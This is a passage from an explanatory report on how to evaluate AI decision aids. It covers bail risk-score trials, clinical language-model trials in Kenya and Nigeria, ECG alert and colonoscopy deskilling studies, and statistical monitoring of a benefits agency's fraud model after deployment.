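The judge released exactly 705 people in each group, so the advice seems to have changed who was released but not how many. The share of correct decisions did not improve significantly, and neither kind of error changed significantly.

The PSA alone would have set cash bail unnecessarily for more people than the judge did, without significantly reducing releases that led to new crimes. The judge was clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

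Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases. It set cash bail unnecessarily even more often than the judge did. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and does not represent current models, and it received only the facts that the PSA uses, while the judge had a hearing. Because the method needs only a recommendation for each past case, researchers could test a current model on the same data without a new trial.

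The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), compared two-year outcomes for defendants whose judge saw the PSA and those whose judge did not. The PSA changed some decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, judges released 45% of the PSA group without a deposit, compared with 58% of the other group. But the share of all defendants accused of new crimes did not differ significantly, at 28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

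This fits the wider evidence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### When a correct decision makes no difference

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself may rarely change what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if given it. If so, even perfectly targeted cash bail could reduce misconduct by only about 5 percentage points compared with releasing everyone without it.

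This shows a limit, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, in their definition of a correct decision. They consider only how a defendant would behave if released without bail, so setting bail for someone who would commit a crime with or without it counts as correct, even though it does not prevent the crime.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for what each defendant would do with and without bail. Some would commit no crime either way, and some would commit one either way. A third group would commit a crime only without bail, and a fourth only with it, perhaps because they lost a job as a result. The decision matters for public safety only in the last two groups, but a conventional risk score can't tell the third group from people who would commit a crime either way.

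Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so this approach needs the stronger assumption that the researchers recorded everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. This is usually implausible, but it is more plausible for Imai and colleagues than for most because they used a PSA trial in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officer's statement. They then used a language model to condense the statements into a few numbers, so their results also depend on those numbers preserving the information that mattered to the judge.

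The Utah data covered 9,855 cases, and judges there were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When they didn't see the recommendations, they set cash bail against them in 52.7% of cases, compared with 9.4% in Dane County. When they did see them, the Utah figure fell to 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs each result. The case for showing judges the PSA is stronger the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself.

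A trial can show when the relative weight of the two errors matters, though not what that weight should be. In the invented bail trial, advice reduced both kinds of error, so it was better at any weight. Suppose instead that the advice had made judges stricter, so that 57% of defendants were released and behaved well and 12% were released and failed. Failures would have fallen by 3 points and unnecessary bail would have risen by 3 points. The advice would then be worthwhile only to someone who thought an unnecessary bail decision was less bad than a failure after release.

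### Users who learn and decisions that interact

The cancellation argument assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect another, but judges and caseworkers remember what they have seen. To make this problem less likely, Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each person's first arrest. They also cite an earlier test that found no sign of such effects.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this test could miss an important kind of interaction. The test changes the order in which cases with advice appear but not their proportion, so it won't detect an effect of that proportion on a judge's habits.

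For instance, judges who see advice in only half of their cases may mostly ignore it, because they want to treat all defendants consistently. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants given bail by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that when judges disagree with the tool, they follow it 40% of the time if they see it in half of their cases, and 60% of the time if they always see it. A trial that randomises cases would measure an increase of 4 points, but full use would produce an increase of 6.

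The trial can also overestimate the effect of full use, because judges may follow the tool less often as the number of high-risk warnings grows. If they follow it 40% of the time during the trial and 30% once every case comes with a score, the trial would again measure 4 points, but full use would produce only 3. The trial result alone can't show whether it is too high or too low.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges with habits like these. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the PSA altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how large the distortion could be, but because the habits were assumed, it doesn't measure the actual distortion in Dane County.

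Randomising caseworkers or offices avoids much of this problem, but it weakens the cancellation argument. With thousands of randomly assigned cases, *g* will be almost equal in the two groups, but with only two offices it could easily be 3 points higher in one than in the other. The true figure behind the estimated 5-point improvement could then be 2 points or 8. Dane County couldn't randomise judges because the data came from only one judge.

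People also get better or worse at using advice over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that this may partly explain why, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Participants can learn when to trust the AI if they see the right answer after each case, but not in a short experiment without feedback. The agency should report monthly results and give caseworkers the same feedback during the trial as they would get afterwards.

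Claims can affect each other even if caseworkers never change, because claims share investigators. If investigators can complete only 2,000 cases a year, using the AI for every claim would leave a backlog of 700 after the first year. A trial that splits claims equally between the AI and the present practice, which produces fewer holds, would produce only 2,050 holds and so a backlog of just 50. Randomising offices would reveal the problem only if each office had its own investigators.

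### Tools that change during the study

Suppliers may update the model before a trial ends. Suppose that, compared with no advice, the original version reduces the error rate by 5 percentage points, and an updated version introduced halfway through the trial increases it by 3. The average would be a 1-point improvement, which describes neither version, and the agency would be about to adopt the harmful one.

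The agency could ask its supplier to keep the model fixed for the whole trial. This gives a clear result, but the supplier may no longer offer that model when the trial ends. Keeping the model fixed shouldn't delay a fix for a serious fault. If updates are unavoidable, the agency can record which version handled each claim, keep randomising after every update and report results for each version separately. Each version then needs enough claims, so frequent small updates may leave too few to judge any of them.

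Even a tool that does not change can come into wider use before the evidence on its outcomes is available. Dane County randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and then had to wait for two years of follow-up. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county official announced that the PSA would go to the court for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later.

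## Comparing better decisions with better outcomes in medical trials

Waiting years for outcomes, as Dane County did, is often impractical, so many evaluators use a *process measure* of how well people made or recorded a decision. In medicine, this could be whether a doctor chose the right treatment rather than whether the patient recovered. Process and outcome measures can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. The clearest example comes from Kenya, where researchers evaluated almost the same tool both ways.

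### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's medical records software includes an AI tool called AI Consult. As the officer fills in the record, a language model checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, then shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for serious ones. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

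Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinical officers access to the decision-support tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and marked the errors. In the last seven weeks, when Penda also coached officers to act on the alerts, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

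The results imply that treatment errors, as judged by the panel, fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Most of the errors evidently didn't keep people ill for a week. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, and a needless antibiotic counts as an error even if the patient recovers.

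It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in care rather than in the notes. The doctors saw only what the officers had written, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer asked about allergies but didn't record the answer, the doctors couldn't tell that the officer had asked. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where this problem is probably worst.

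Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors and supplied some of the authors. When its GPT-4.1 model rated the notes, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because one AI was rating notes that another had helped to shape.

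In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested how a nearly identical tool affected patient outcomes. Their randomised trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

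The trial's results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and for rare events the ratio is close to one group's event rate divided by the other's. A ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first three rows below, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last two.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
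| More comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| More appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The tool improved the notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that it helped patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

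### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which would mean about a quarter fewer failures. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the clinics supplied different shares of the two patient groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the patients with the tool and 13% of those without it.

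Suppose there were only two clinics, patients at the first were much sicker, and the tool reduced failures by a quarter at both.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 2,400 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool looks harmful overall only because officers who had it saw more of the sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, and the trial's statistical model does something similar. The model also accounts for differences between officers, so a few officers with many failures don't dominate the result.

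The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and the main analysis used it. But an adjustment that changes the direction of a result calls for more caution, because the result then depends on the model. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the estimation method pulls each clinic's result towards the average for all of them.

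If 2.0% of patients fail treatment without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to 1.5% with it (confidence interval 1.1% to 2.2%). This is weak evidence against the large benefit that the researchers planned the trial to detect, a fall from 2% to 1%. A second analysis with a different statistical method gave an interval for the odds ratio of 0.50 to 1.12, which just includes a halving. The results are compatible with a useful reduction of a quarter, with no effect and with slight harm.

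The claim in the paper's abstract that the tool is safe is also too strong. Death or hospital admission affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, but the interval includes almost twice the odds of these events with the tool. The paper's discussion section says that the lack of a difference should not be treated as proof of equal safety.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial that could detect a modest benefit would have to be much larger. If *p*₁ is the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ is the rate with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

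*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance and 80% power. The trial then has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference if the tool makes none, and an 80% chance of detecting the assumed difference if it is real. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005², or about 10,800 patients per group.

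| Failure rate with the tool, against 2% without | Patients per group | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The required sample size rises quickly as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The last column multiplies the sample by 1.5, as the trial's planners did, because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results.

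The trial enrolled about 9,700 patients in 12 weeks. At that rate, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take around 40 weeks, and detecting a fall to 1.8% would take more than five years, by which time Penda would surely have replaced the model. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

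The same formula shows that the trial doesn't contradict the earlier study. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell by the same 13% as errors did, the failure rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients per group, even without allowing for clustering. The trial had about 4,700. It would probably have missed the improvement seen in the notes even if that improvement was real and fully passed on to patients.

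The benefits agency could measure differences in some outcomes more easily than in others. The AI-supported system wrongly holds about 1.5% of honest claims and the present practice about 0.6%, a difference that a trial could detect with around 2,200 honest claims per group. If one wrongful hold in 50 leads to an eviction, a trial comparing evictions would need about 111,000 honest claims per group, or more than two years of the agency's entire caseload. In practice, the agency would count wrongful holds and assume that fewer of them mean fewer evictions.

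### When reviewers disagree about the same patients

The ratings of AI Consult came from doctors who had never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received advice from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one came after the AI's advice.

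The study covered 660 patients between January and May 2025. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model only as GPT-4, a family that dates from 2023.

After seeing the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. Three academic doctors, who read the notes but did not meet the patients, also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference between the original and revised plans.

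| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before the AI's advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | 0.9 points lower, not significant |
| On-site physicians, for the patients the academics reviewed | 59 | 93% | 3.6 points lower, not significant |
| Academic doctors | 59 | 63% | 15.8 points lower, significant |

The first row leaves out early patients because a software fault always showed their physicians the unassisted plan first. The academics' 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the on-site physician thought that the original plan was especially harmful or that the revision had made a big difference. But the last two rows cover the same patients, so this selection can't explain why the two sets of doctors disagreed.

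Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI's advice led health workers to do more about it, and the academics expected this to help more than the physicians expected. Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment. The earlier plan for the study, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), listed the on-site physicians' ratings as a primary outcome and the academics' as a secondary one, so the researchers didn't choose between them after seeing the results.

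Laboratory tests provided a third way to assess the health workers' plans. After the AI's advice, the plans included 22 fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria. They also included more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections, but nearly all the additional tests were for patients who didn't have the condition. Blood tests showed that 49 patients had anaemia, and the plans included an anaemia test for four of them before the advice and five after it. Planned treatment for the three conditions did not become more accurate.

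The health workers were supposed to filter the advice, and the researchers had trained them to treat it as fallible. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each recommendation would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further away, barely better than choosing at random. Laboratory studies of people working with AI have found the same weakness, but this trial involved real patients.

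The on-site physicians are an imperfect standard too, as they ordered blood tests for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia. Because no patient received treatment based on a health worker's plan, the study has no patient outcomes and can't show whether the AI would have made people healthier. It does show that a favourable review of written notes may not be confirmed by someone who has seen the patient. Such a review was also the main evidence in the first Penda study.

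### A trial that found fewer deaths

In April 2024, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that most of the 88 published randomised trials of medical AI had used intermediate measures, such as whether doctors detected a polyp. He was introducing a trial whose main outcome was deaths, which none of the 88 had used.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. Physicians received a report for each patient in the AI group, along with a warning if the predicted risk of death was high. The AI was a specialised deep-learning model, not a language model, and it predates the 2024 paper.

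Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which is a large benefit for a warning message. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the two groups' death rates over the period, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

The benefit is more believable because it was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69), the only patients for whom the AI sent warnings. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group, so the warnings seem to have changed what doctors did.

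The result still warrants caution. The interval only just excludes no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, the trial would have needed about 12,200 patients per group, but it had about 8,000. When a trial is small for the effect being studied, a positive result tends to overestimate that effect. One secondary result looks exaggerated, with 0.2% of high-risk patients in the AI group dying of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the control group. Only about a tenth of patients were high-risk, so that difference is based on roughly 20 deaths. Lin and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths, and several of them could profit from sales of the technology.

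A different electrocardiogram alert had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of an AI alert for hearts that pump weakly. Death rates were 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00). The share of patients who had an ultrasound scan of the heart was also almost identical, at 17.1% and 17.3%. The alert didn't lead to more scans, and this process measure helps to explain why it didn't save lives.

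Studies of medical AI report better processes much more often than better outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found only nine studies that compared AI in live use with usual care. Process measures improved consistently. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised, and in the fourth the benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had labelled high-risk. For heart disease, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports consistent improvements in detection and modest improvements in outcomes such as deaths.

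### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

A process measure is a reasonable substitute if improving it reliably improves the outcome. If the benefits agency wants to judge its system by the share of holds for which the caseworker recorded an adequate reason, it should first check four conditions.

| Condition | How it could fail at the agency |
|---|---|
| Improving the measure is known to improve the outcome | Caseworkers who write better reasons still hold just as many honest claims |
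| The AI can't improve the score by itself | A language model drafts a convincing reason for every hold, including the wrongful ones |
| Assessors know things that the file leaves out | Assessors read only the file, so nobody notices a missing payslip |
| The measure includes the system's costs | Caseworkers spend longer on each file, and other claimants wait longer |

For the first condition, the agency needs evidence that wrongful holds fall when something makes caseworkers write better reasons. A correlation between good written reasons and correct holds isn't enough, because the cases with good reasons might have been clearer to begin with.

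Ratings of AI Consult's notes don't meet the second and third conditions. The fourth was also a concern in the 2025 study, where the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A doctor who reads the notes from one visit can't tell whether other patients had to wait longer. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Time to antibiotics is a more promising measure for sepsis, because writing better notes doesn't get the drug to the patient sooner. In one trial that Taj and colleagues include, an AI warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut that time from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the AI group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The trial had 598 patients at one hospital, so it can't establish on its own that faster antibiotics caused the improvement.

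The best argument for process measures is that the alternative is often no evidence. If a trial takes five years, people will use the tool for five years without knowing whether it works. Outcomes also depend on things clinicians can't control, such as whether patients take their medicine, and these can hide a real improvement in care. Agweyu and colleagues say it is an open question which primary outcome is right for a general-purpose tool in primary care. Measures for one disease miss most of what the tool does, and deaths are too rare to be a useful measure.

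Outcomes can also be misleading. In the first Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted. An evaluator who treated visits to other providers as a sign of bad care would have rated the inappropriate prescribing as better.

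However, someone who relies on process measures may never discover that those measures have stopped tracking outcomes. The people who run a system can usually influence how it records decisions, and they have an incentive to choose measures on which it does well. In Nigeria, an evaluator who asked only the health workers and the academics would have reported a clear success.

Outcome evidence matters more when relying on a wrong process measure would do more harm. AI Consult's model cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the rest of the system, and average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If the better notes don't help patients, Penda has lost little. A fraud model that stops people's income can do serious harm even while its paperwork improves, so the agency needs outcome evidence before it relies on the paperwork.

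One compromise is to measure both process and outcomes in a single large trial, and only process between trials. Suppose the agency's trial finds that when caseworkers check payment records before every hold, wrongful holds fall by a third. After a minor update to the model, the agency could confirm within days that caseworkers are still making those checks. But if an update changes which claims the model flags, the checks may no longer catch the errors that matter, and the agency would have to count wrongful holds again.

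## Watching outcomes after deployment

A trial shows only how the system worked at the time. Once the agency adopts the system, fraudsters adapt, the supplier releases updates and caseworkers form new habits, so the agency has to keep measuring what happens to claimants. Some results arrive late because the agency's standard counts missed rent and debts twelve months after each claim. The agency also never learns about most of the fraudulent claims it pays.

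### Earlier signals

The agency can pair each outcome with something it sees sooner, but every such signal can mislead.

| Outcome | Earlier signal | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims held | Share of flagged claims that caseworkers release | It rises when caseworkers get better, and also when the model gets worse |
| Wrongful holds left uncorrected | Number of appeals and share that succeed | Appeals fall when people give up |
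| Missed rent and debts | Days from hold to payment | The average can improve while the slowest cases get slower |
| Frauds paid | Frauds that investigators confirm | The number falls when there is less fraud, and also when the model misses more |
| Any of these, months later | Shifts in the input data, such as average declared income | A higher minimum wage shifts the data harmlessly, while a new kind of fraud may not shift them at all |

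The agency knows the release rate (often called the override rate) the same day, but the rate alone doesn't show why it changed. Caseworkers normally release 2,300 of the 5,000 flagged claims, or 46%. Suppose that rises to 50%. The model may have got worse, so that only 1,000 of its flags are frauds and caseworkers, with unchanged error rates, hold 1,600 honest claims instead of 1,440. Or the caseworkers may have got better and now hold only 1,240 honest claims. The agency can tell which happened once investigators finish with the held claims, which takes weeks rather than a year. In the first case 36% of holds would turn out to be justified, and in the second 50% would.

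### When a fall in accuracy is good news

A model's measured performance can fall because people acted on its predictions and prevented harm, as it did when the doctors treated patients at high risk of a heart attack. Suppose the share of the agency's flagged claims that are fraudulent drops from 28% to 14%. Half the fraudsters may have stopped trying because they learned that the agency checks payroll records. Or there may be as much fraud as before, and the model is finding half as much of it.

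| | Half as much fraud | Model finds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims received | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds flagged | 700 | 700 |
| Frauds stopped | 630 | 630 |
| Honest claims held | 1,720 | 1,720 |
| Frauds paid | 370 | 1,370 |

The agency's records contain only the three middle rows, which are the same in both cases, so it can't tell whether the system is deterring fraud or missing it without investigating some of the claims the model didn't flag. Either way, the agency should probably flag fewer claims, because wrongful holds have risen from 1,440 to 1,720.

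### Random audits of unflagged claims

With 600 frauds among the 95,000 unflagged claims, a thorough audit of 1,000 chosen at random would find about six, but could easily find three or ten by chance. If it found six, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.2 to 13 frauds per 1,000 claims, or roughly 200 to 1,240 missed frauds in total.

| Claims audited | Frauds found | Missed frauds consistent with the result | Honest people investigated |
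|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 200 to 1,240 | 994 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 380 to 880 | 3,975 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 460 to 770 | 9,937 |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many audits. If the agency's investigators can complete only 2,000 cases a year, even the smallest audit would take half their time, and honest claimants already on hold would wait longer. Nearly everyone audited is also honest, and the agency can reduce the burden on them by paying their claims as normal during the audit, checking its own records before contacting anyone, and not choosing the same person twice in a year. Given what happened under Robodebt, it shouldn't treat a failure to reply as fraud.

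It could also concentrate on claims that scored just below the cut-off, which would probably turn up more fraud per file. But kinds of fraud the model doesn't recognise may score very low, so the sample has to include some very low-scoring claims too.

Even a low error rate among auditors matters a great deal when fraud is this rare. If they wrongly judged 0.5% of honest claimants to be fraudulent, they would report 11 frauds in an audit of 1,000 instead of 6, and the agency would think the model was missing almost twice as much fraud as it really was. A second investigator should therefore check every case the auditors judge fraudulent.

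Audits of confirmed frauds are much cheaper. In the earlier example, the agency recorded 144 honest claimants as fraudsters because they missed a deadline. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen fraud findings would uncover about ten of these claimants. An agency worried about wrongful accusations could start with this kind of audit.

A language model could do some of this checking at lower cost, but it would need monitoring too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers AI "judges" that assess the output of other clinical AI. If a judge's ratings change, either the clinical system or the judge may have changed. Having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases with answers from clinicians can reveal a change in the judge. This test can't show whether the judge is still reliable on current patients, so clinicians also have to review new cases, including some the judge accepted.

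### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Many organisations have no rule for deciding when a week of poor outcomes is due to more than chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) observes that hospitals often rely on average performance figures that clinicians check by hand and only occasionally, so patients may already have been seriously harmed by the time someone checks. It cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

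The agency wrongly holds about 28 honest claims in a normal week. If these mistakes happen independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 5.3 (the square root of 28). A traditional control chart raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its average, which here means 44 or more wrongful holds in a week. That would immediately catch the faulty update that caused 111 a week. It would be slow to catch a rise of about a fifth, to 34 a week, because most weeks would still be below 44.

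A running total, known as a CUSUM, is better at detecting small, lasting changes. Each week, the agency adds the number of wrongful holds and subtracts 31, which is halfway between the normal 28 and the 34 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. If it reaches 20, the agency investigates. Suppose five weeks bring 30, 36, 33, 40 and 35 wrongful holds. The weekly totals are 0, 5, 7, 16 and 20, so the agency investigates in the fifth week even though no week reached 44 wrongful holds.

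| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 34 a week | Additional wrongful holds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 or more in one week | About two a year | 4 weeks | About 20 |
| 44 or more in one week | About one in six years | 18 weeks | About 110 |
| Running total reaches 20 | About one in five years | 7 weeks | About 40 |

Lowering the weekly limit from 44 to 38 raises the alarm sooner but causes two needless investigations a year. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an investigation takes an analyst one day, but not if it means suspending the system. The agency could use a sensitive rule to start an investigation and a stricter one, like the stop rule described earlier, to suspend new holds.

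These figures are optimistic in two ways. The agency learns that a hold was wrongful only after an investigation, so if investigations take six weeks, a seven-week delay becomes about thirteen weeks. Real weekly counts also vary more than chance alone would suggest, because of holidays, staff shortages and batches of similar claims. The agency should therefore set its limits using its own past data.

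More charts also mean more false alarms. If the agency tracked five measures in each of ten regions, and each chart gave a false alarm once every six years, the agency would get about eight false alarms a year. But if it kept only a national chart, it could miss a failure that affected one region or one group of claimants.

### Changes that reopen the assurance

Some changes should make the agency recheck its evidence without waiting for an alarm.

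| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The flags fall on the same kinds of claim | A rerun of old claims, then a staged rollout |
| New prompt or output format | Similar accuracy means similar decisions | A claim-by-claim comparison of old and new results |
| New data source | Records are current and belong to the right person | Shadow running, with a sample checked against claimants' documents |
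| New user group | Caseworkers hold 40% of honest flagged claims | The test on closed files, using the new staff |
| Heavier workload | Caseworkers have time to find mistakes | The same test with less time per file |
| New law | Past cases have the right answers | Legal review, then new answers for the old cases |

The model needs a separate check for each new group of claimants, because a model trained on employees' claims may do badly on claims from self-employed people.

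The agency's contract should require the supplier to announce updates, and the agency could also run the same few hundred old claims through the model every night to catch any unannounced ones. For a conventional fraud score, any difference in the results means that something has changed. A language model's answers may vary from night to night even when nothing has changed, so the agency would first have to measure how much they normally vary.

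Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each increase wrongful holds by 4% increase them by 22% in total, though none would look alarming on its own. The agency should therefore compare each version with the one it tested in the trial, rather than with the previous version. It should also give its evidence an expiry date, because performance can decline even if nobody deliberately changes anything. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) cites a study in which the performance of a model that marks out areas on scans for cancer radiotherapy had declined three years after deployment.

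### Whether people lose their skills

The people in the system can also change. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

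The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

That is a large drop for three months, and the doctors may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many procedures as before. The patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have had less time. The centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

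Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopy patients, compared with 22.4% in unassisted procedures during the same period and 28.4% before AI was introduced. AI therefore appears to help only when compared with unassisted procedures from the same period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, since doctors in those trials also alternated between working with and without it. An agency that lets the same caseworkers handle claims with and without flags could overestimate the value of its model in the same way.

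A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies that they performed before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away. It measured skill by the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

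| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

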